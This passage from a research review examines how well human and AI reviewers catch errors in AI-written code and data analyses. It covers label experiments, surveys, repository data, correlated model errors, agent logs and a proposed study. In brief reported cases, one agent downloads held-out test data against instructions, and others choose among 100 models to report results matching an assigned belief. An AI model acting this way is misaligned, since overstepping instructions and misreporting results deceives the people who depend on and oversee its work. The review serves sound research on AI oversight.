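Expectations about AI also affected what people looked for. Twenty participants said they applied the same standards to all the code, but 12 said they changed their criteria for the AI passages. Those who trusted AI more expected sound logic and looked for untidy or inconsistent code, while those who trusted it less focused on the logic. A label could therefore change which errors people find without changing how many.

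Khojah and colleagues planted faults in every file, so they could have tested this. But they chose not to score participants on how many they found, and told the participants so in advance.

Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, also gave 447 Microsoft engineers code containing planted bugs. Each engineer reviewed four pieces of code, with two randomly varied labels for whether the author had used AI and whether the author was a junior or a very senior engineer. The AI label had no detectable effect on how engineers rated the code or its author, or on how many comments they wrote. The researchers did not report how many of the comments identified a bug, so the results don't show whether engineers caught as many errors in code labelled as written with AI.

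The engineers did rate the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when they thought a junior engineer had written it. But the AI label appeared in a short message accompanying the code, and the researchers did not check how many engineers noticed it. Some clearly did, since 28 of 238 pieces of feedback on work with the AI label mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the rest.

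Three earlier studies that Butler and colleagues describe found a penalty for AI. In one, at a large Chinese technology company, reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. Nearly all of this penalty came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI tools themselves. At Microsoft, 98% of the engineers in the experiment used AI to write code, which may explain why they showed no such bias. The label in that experiment also described AI as a tool a human author had used, and reviewers may react differently to work that AI did by itself.

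Another of the three studies comes closer to data analysis, with 13 experiments covering tasks from analytics to creative writing. Participants placed less trust in people who disclosed that they had used AI. But this doesn't show that reviewers would catch more errors in those people's work, since a reviewer can think less of an author and still miss the same errors.

Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, tested whether people would abandon work they had judged better. Participants read about four real security flaws and chose between two fixes for each. AI had written all the fixes, but after each choice the researchers told participants that a person had written one and AI the other. Participants could then change their choice.

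Participants switched in 17% of cases when told that AI had written the fix they chose, and in 6% when told that a person had. The difference came from the 79 students whose answers the researchers analysed. The 14 professionals switched in two of 28 cases under each label, but that is too few cases to rule out an effect as large as the students'.

Switching shows a preference for human work, but it doesn't show better reviewing. Both fixes had already passed the relevant tests, and the researchers did not assess whether participants' final choice was the better one. Any participant who first chose the better fix and then switched because of the label would have ended up with the worse one.

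### What reviewers say they require

Programmers often propose changes to shared code through pull requests, which let others review a change before it becomes part of the project. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, asking the same questions about how they review pull requests written mainly by people and those written mainly by AI.

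In the survey, 61% of respondents said they require more evidence before approving AI-written code, and 65% said they trust it less at the outset. If they still had doubts after review, 44% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one. Respondents were more likely to accept their own reasoning through critical cases as enough evidence to approve AI code than human code (55% against 29%), and they relied less on whether AI code came with enough tests. For AI code, 29% said unclear responsibility was a reason to pause a review, compared with 15% for human code.

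These answers describe what people believe they do, which may be stricter than what they actually do. In the eye-tracking experiment, participants described a more thorough review than their eye movements showed. Asking about AI and human code side by side may also encourage respondents to report a difference.

People seem to be less strict with code that AI writes for them. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) reports that only 25% of 116 survey respondents thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. All but one had at least once accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, and those who read more carefully reported that this happened less often. These figures cover people's own use of AI rather than their reviews of others' work, but someone who asks AI for an analysis and uses the result is often its only reviewer.

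### How often people review AI-written code

Records from GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code, show what reviewers do. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests in well-known projects and found that 61% received no review from anyone. That is a high figure, but it has no human comparison. For a subset of projects that also had suitable human-written pull requests, the researchers could compare the two. The percentages and averages below are calculated from their counts and cover all the pull requests in each group:

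| | Written by AI | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Reviewed by a person or by AI | 71% | 65% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 30% | 31% |
| Reviewed only by people | 6% | 17% |
| Human comments per pull request, excluding instructions to software | 0.43 | 0.74 |

In the same projects, AI-written code was slightly more likely to get some kind of review and about as likely to get one from a person. But about a quarter of people's comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed test. Excluding these instructions, people wrote about 40% fewer comments per pull request on AI-written code than on human-written code.

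Even those other comments weren't all criticism, because the researchers included short remarks such as "thanks". Fewer comments could also mean there was less to criticise. And a person who comments on an AI agent's work may have assigned the task, in which case they aren't an independent reviewer.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that people reviewed AI-written code less often in open-source projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. They counted a pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author had formally reviewed it. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detected sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use.

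This gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight instead of each pull request. For example, nine contributors might each submit 10 pull requests, of which people review 80%, while a tenth submits 110, of which people review 60%. People would then review 69% of all the pull requests, but the average rate per contributor would be 78%. The lower rate for AI-written code therefore seems to come from a minority of prolific contributors, not from reviewers generally neglecting AI work.

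People were much less likely to review pull requests from the 42 accounts that used automation to submit very large numbers of them. They reviewed fewer than 30% of these requests, or about 40% in projects active throughout the period. But the rate for such accounts was only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in common use. The researchers also selected the accounts by volume, whether or not they used AI.

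Human-written code also seems to be getting less attention. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor in these projects nearly tripled the amount of code they submitted. Meanwhile, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by 64% for pull requests with signs of AI use and by 54% for the rest. Both figures use the same 2024 baseline because the researchers could not detect any AI use then. Some of the code without signs of AI use probably came from AI too, since the researchers could identify only AI use that left a trace. The decline may therefore have more to do with how much code there is to review than with who wrote it.

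### Why stricter standards can go with less review

Reviewers can demand more evidence for AI-written code even if people review less of it, so the survey and the repository data don't necessarily conflict. Survey respondents described how they judge a change once they are reviewing it, while the repository data also include changes that nobody reviewed.

The share of changes people review and the share of errors they find in those changes both affect how many errors they catch. In an invented example, people review 80% of human-written changes and find 40% of the errors in those they review. They catch 32% of all the errors, assuming that errors are equally common in the changes they skip. If they review only 60% of AI-written changes but stricter standards raise the detection rate to 50%, they catch 30% of all the errors, slightly less than for human-written changes despite the better reviews.

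There is some evidence that people put more work into reviewing code when AI wrote it. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations on GitHub in which human reviewers went through more rounds of discussion for AI-written code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers checked the code more closely, or that AI agents needed more attempts to satisfy them.

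Bodkin and colleagues may also have missed strict reviews, because they counted only pull requests that projects accepted within eight weeks. Many survey respondents say they would block an AI-written change if its author couldn't explain it, but those reviews would not be counted. The measured review rate could therefore be low even if reviewers were rejecting many other AI-written changes.

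## Whether human-review rates carry over to analyses made by AI

Label experiments show how people react when they believe AI made something. Other researchers have given participants AI output, or values presented as AI output, and recorded which errors the participants noticed. None of the studies described here included matching human work, so they can't show directly whether people check AI analyses better or worse than human ones.

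### People checking AI output

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find shortcomings in eight AI analyses of a fictional television company's sales. Participants read a plain-English account of each analysis but did not see the code. A note on every task warned them that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best reviewers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 base pay.

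Participants did not catch any flaw reliably. In one task, the AI was supposed to look for the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed. Most missed that an explanation of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, a flaw that takes knowledge of marketing rather than statistics to spot. In a second survey, Virk and Liu split each analysis into separate steps, and eight of nine people noticed the untested prices. When Virk and Liu also listed alternative methods beside each step, only four of nine noticed.

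These results don't give a detection rate, because Virk and Liu counted any shortcoming that they or a participant identified. Some of these, such as a measure of accuracy that managers would find hard to interpret, were not strictly errors.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check numbers that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw ten tables and checked one value for each. The researchers had chosen the values themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

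| Type of error | How often people caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| A number from the wrong cell of the table | 77% |
| A number that broke the task's rules on what to count | 31% |

Participants also rejected some correct values. Understanding why one of these was correct took some knowledge of emissions accounting, and only 21% accepted it. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, but they also rejected more correct values.

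The pattern resembles Panko's finding for spreadsheets made by people, where inspectors caught close to 90% of simple typing and pointing mistakes but did far worse on faulty logic. But Beck and colleagues told all participants that the values came from AI, so the study had no comparison group. The participants were also online workers with no stake in the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies in which people relied too much on automated advice and four in which they did not. The evidence for over-reliance was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs.

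Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, used more qualified reviewers. They had AI agents study four questions, such as whether coffee affects health, and gave 40 of the analyses to people with PhD-level statistical training. Three reviewers, who didn't know that AI had made the analysis, judged whether each one contained a methodological error so serious that nobody should trust the estimate. For 31 of the 40 analyses, at least two of the three reviewers found no such error.

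Miao and colleagues report that at least two of the three reviewers passed 31 of the 40 analyses. They take this as evidence that most of the analyses were sound, but the reviewers barely agreed on which ones. The published agreement score (0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement) implies that all three gave the same verdict on about 16 analyses. The average reviewer passed 69% of analyses. If each had passed 69% at random, all three would have agreed on about 14, and at least two would have passed about 31, matching the reported result.

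The reviewers saw only a summary of each method, about as detailed as one in a published paper, so they could not have found coding errors. They may also have disagreed about defensible choices. Statisticians might disagree just as much about human analyses, but the study didn't include any.

In *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025), two students separately checked 198 AI descriptions of passages from financial analysts' reports. One judged 157 fully correct and the other 182. The paper reports a combined accuracy of 73.23%, or 145 out of 198, which is apparently the number both students passed. If so, the students flagged 41 and 16 descriptions, with only four in common. Pólya's method for proofreaders, which uses the overlap between two readers to estimate the total number of errors, would then put the number of faulty descriptions at 164 out of 198. More likely, the students applied different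 standards or flagged many correct descriptions.

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, planted 36 errors in an AI-written paper about protein mutations, after discarding the easiest ones, and gave eight people an hour to review it. Four of them had the paper and the code but could not use AI. Together they found one planted error, an average of 0.25 each. The other four also had the AI agent's records and an AI assistant that could search them, and they found an average of 3.5 each.

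Those averages are under 1% and about 10% of the planted errors. The human-only teams that searched economics and political science papers found 22% of known errors, but they usually had three members and seven hours. Some of the errors in the AI paper may also have been detectable only by comparing the paper with the agent's logs, which the first group did not have.

### More errors, or fewer

Even if reviewers catch the same share of errors in AI analyses as in human ones, the share of passed analyses that are wrong may differ, because it also depends on how many were faulty before review. In the earlier example, a quarter of analyses are faulty, and reviewers flag 60% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones, so 13% of the analyses they pass are wrong. If half of AI analyses were faulty, reviewers would have to flag 87% of the faulty ones to keep that share at 13%. If only 5% were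 faulty, reviewers could miss all of them and 5.5% of the passed analyses would be wrong.

None of these studies shows which case is closer to the truth, and the answer will change as models improve. That uncertainty is a reason to measure how often AI analyses are wrong, but it doesn't cast doubt on the 60%. An organisation could have someone thoroughly check a random sample of its AI analyses, then use the error rate they find in the formula.

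The detection rate might change if errors became rare, as it does in visual search. Beck and colleagues tested something similar by making the first three values all correct for some people and all wrong for others. This made no meaningful difference to how well people judged the other seven values. But an analyst might see a much longer run of correct values over months of good work from an AI.

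### Errors of other kinds

Detection rates from past experiments depend on which errors the researchers planted. At the rates Beck and colleagues measured, people would catch 72% of errors if four fifths were wrong digits and the rest broke the task's rules, and 41% if those proportions were reversed.

AI agents make errors that are hard to see because the code runs and the output looks normal. *Fail Loudly* (2026) calls these silent errors and reports that they persist even in an agent that repeatedly checks its own work. In one example, an agent tried to merge two tables without a column to match them on. In one of Queen and colleagues' projects, an agent treated genes as related because their names began with the same letters, putting every gene whose name starts with CD into one family. This error undermined that round's conclusion.

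But people make the same kinds of error, such as the unsorted rows in Moretti's code and the misspelled cities in the housing study. Applying human detection rates to AI work separately for each type of error therefore seems safer than applying the overall average.

### Mistakes that models share

Double programming depends on two people seldom making the same mistake, but two AI models may do so quite often. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked a wrong answer at random from the three available. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

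In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although on 98.4% of questions at least one model was right.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since exam writers include wrong answers that tempt people too. Without the same figures for people, the percentages don't show that models share more mistakes than people do.

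Program code allows a closer comparison. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's missile-interceptor experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used the original specification, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the entry test.

| Per million tests | Students' programs (27) | AI agents' programs (48) |
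|---|---|---|
| Average failures of one program | 702 | 387 |
| Tests on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | 126 | 115 |
| Average failures of three programs using a majority vote | about 40 | 131 |

The AI programs failed together on about four times as many tests as chance would produce, compared with ten times for the students' programs. But voting in groups of three, which fails only when at least two of the programs fail, removed about two thirds of the AI programs' failures, compared with about 94% of the students'. The average group of AI programs failed 131 times, and only 429 tests had any shared failures, so at least 18 of the 48 AI programs must have failed together on some tests. At most eight student programs failed on the same test.

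Using different models helps only a little. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among three programs from different models gave 43% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, compared with less than 30% when one model wrote all three.

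Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why the benefit can be small. If two checkers wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept a false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

If two checkers each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both would accept 1% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, which Gorbett and colleagues estimated for models from the same family, both would accept 4.2%. With their estimate of 0.26 for models from different families, both would accept 3.3%. They based these correlations on the models' internal activity, not their written answers. In their own data, pairing models from different families lowered the rate of shared errors from 9.8% to 8.9% by one method but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9%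 by another. A more accurate checker may therefore be more useful than one from a different company.

AI models can make the same mistakes as one another, which is a reason to distrust agreement between AI analysts, or between an AI analyst and an AI reviewer. These shared mistakes don't make a human reviewer less likely to find an error.

### More analyses than people can read

Each agent in Miao and colleagues' study took about 15 minutes and $1.68 to try 100 statistical models and report one. At that speed, one agent could finish 32 analyses in an eight-hour day, while a referee who spent two hours on each could review four. If the referee found 60% of the errors in those four, and errors were equally common in the rest, 92.5% of the errors in the day's analyses would go uncaught. Checking AI output is also tiring; people who evaluated AI answers in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reported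 an overwhelming mental load.

Analyses that nobody uses arguably don't need review. Auditors test samples, and clinical trial units program only their riskiest work twice.

But a reviewer who sees only the reported analysis can't check how it was chosen. Miao and colleagues assigned some AI agents the belief that immigration reduces support for the welfare state and others the opposite belief. The agents tended to report results that fitted their assigned beliefs, even after the researchers had shuffled the immigration figures so that there was no real effect. Reports from the two groups passed an AI review at similar rates. The fault lay in how the agents chose among 100 models, which a reviewer could not see from the final report.

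### Nobody to question

A reviewer can ask a human analyst why three days are missing from the data. *Beyond fabrication* points out that people often read an AI agent's report without seeing the code, logs or intermediate files behind it, and there is no author who can explain them. A new session with the same model can offer an explanation, but that explanation may only be a guess based on the files.

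Human authors don't always answer either, as Wiebe found when he emailed Moretti. Whoever commissions an AI analysis can still take responsibility for it, as a manager does for a junior employee's work.

An AI assistant with good records can also answer some questions. One of Queen and colleagues' reviewers disputed an inconsistency that the assistant had flagged, pointing to a figure in the paper. The assistant then distinguished the two quantities it had confused and withdrew the claim. This was useful, but an assistant that withdraws a mistaken claim when challenged might also withdraw a correct one.

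It is unclear whether accountability affects detection rates much. Junior auditors do better work when they expect a review, but BMJ reviewers did not find more errors when they signed their reports, and a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

### Complete code and logs

Reviewers of human work rarely see everything the analyst did. Only about 30% of the 110 economics and political science papers came with both raw data and the code that cleaned it. An AI agent, by contrast, can save every command, result and abandoned attempt.

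Queen and colleagues measured how much an agent's records help an AI auditor. They took 50 claims from an agent's report and altered 25 of them, for example by inflating a result or deleting a caveat. The auditor scored 0.965 with the agent's records and 0.268 with only the report, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed errors and false alarms.

The auditor had an easier task than a reviewer of a real analysis, because it only had to check the report against the records. If the agent had made a mistake in the analysis and described it faithfully, the claim would still have matched the records. Also, half of the claims were false, far more than a reviewer would normally see.

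In another case, an audit of the records found that an agent had downloaded the data reserved for testing its predictions, despite instructions not to, and identified the round in which this happened. The researchers restored the project to its state before that round, tightened the controls and ran the rest again. Few human projects keep records that would make this possible.

Many AI projects also lack the records needed to check them. *Beyond the Text* (2026) examined 188 collections of files from automated research agents and found that 92 lacked enough evidence for a reliable check, usually because data or trained models were unavailable. Disorganised records are also less useful. When Queen and colleagues tested auditors on another agent's files, one alteration removed the report's warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors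 that faced this alteration missed it.

### Cheap re-running

Reproducing an economics paper by hand costs about $365. For about $100, Miao and colleagues had agents produce more than 6,000 analyses of the immigration question, of which 4,392 passed an AI review. A reviewer can see where a reported result falls among these analyses. One human team reported a strong negative effect, and only about 3% of the AI analyses were as extreme. Of 897 human results on the question, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5% of the AI results.

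This comparison can warn a reviewer that a result is unusual even when every step looks reasonable, which reading a single analysis can't do. But an unusual result may be right, and the comparison depends on which analyses the agents tend to try. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the set with a different company's model, 93% of the human results were classified the same way, as either inside or outside the extreme 5%. That could mean the method is reliable, or that the two models tend to try similar analyses.

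### AI checkers

AI reviewers can find errors in human work too, but AI analyses often come with code and logs that these reviewers can search. In Queen and colleagues' experiment, reviewers with an AI assistant found 14 times as many planted errors as those without. Each group had four people, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain. The assisted group also had the agent's records, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the AI assistant.

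Weaker AI reviewers miss most errors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models, Pixtral-Large and Qwen2.5-VL, on 145 errors in manuscripts. The models found 12% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22% when told to verify the contents, compared with about 30% of major errors for the BMJ's referees. Neither model detected any of the reversed trends in an ordinary review. More recent models are stronger, but better scores on known errors don't establish how well they judge whole analyses. In Miao and colleagues' study, a GPT-5.4 reviewer agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 28 of 40 analyses, which the researchers call moderate agreement.

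Some checks avoid the problem of shared mistakes because they don't rely on a model's judgement. The system in *Fail Loudly* applies fixed rules to each operation. It refused the merge that had no matching column, so the agent had to find a proper way to pair the entries. On three sets of test problems, the system reduced both silent errors and unfinished tasks. Programmers could apply the same rules to human code, but an agent can respond to every warning immediately and doesn't tire of them.

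### The experiment that would settle the matter

To find out whether human rates carry over, researchers would need to put the same errors into human and AI analyses and vary what reviewers believe about each. People and AI agents would first analyse the same datasets from the same specification. The researchers would correct every error they could find, then plant the same ones in both versions, such as a merge that duplicates rows or a filter that drops patients whose age is missing. They would leave some copies without planted errors to count false alarms.

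They would then randomly label each analysis as human or AI work, so that half the labels were false. If reviewers found fewer errors in the AI analyses regardless of the label, the AI work itself would be harder to check. If they found fewer errors in analyses labeled as AI work, regardless of who had done them, their beliefs about AI would be the cause. If neither the true source nor the label made a difference, human detection rates would carry over for those types of error.

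Reviewers would need the data as well as the code. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) reports that some analysts checked AI work mainly through the data, while others mainly followed the procedure. Reviewers might also recognise AI code by its style and disbelieve a false label, so the researchers should ask them afterwards who they thought had written it. Putting all the code into one style would hide these clues, but it might also remove features that make AI code easier or harder to check.

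The experiment would need about 390 opportunities to catch an error in human work, and as many in AI work, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 60% from one of 50%. If each reviewer checked one faulty analysis of each kind, 390 reviewers would be enough, somewhat more than the 288 researchers in the experiment on coding errors in published papers. Detecting whether the label matters more for AI work than for human work would take several times as many reviewers.

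Planting identical errors removes any difference in the kinds of error people and AI make, so a second part of the experiment should use analyses with their original errors. A separate team should first search these analyses for errors, spending much longer than the reviewers will have. This search would also show how often each kind of analysis is wrong before review, which the formula for passed work requires. The researchers could give half the reviewers the agents' logs and an AI checker, to test whether these help as much as their advocates expect. They should also keep the human analyses and the list of errors to repeat the comparison when new models come out.
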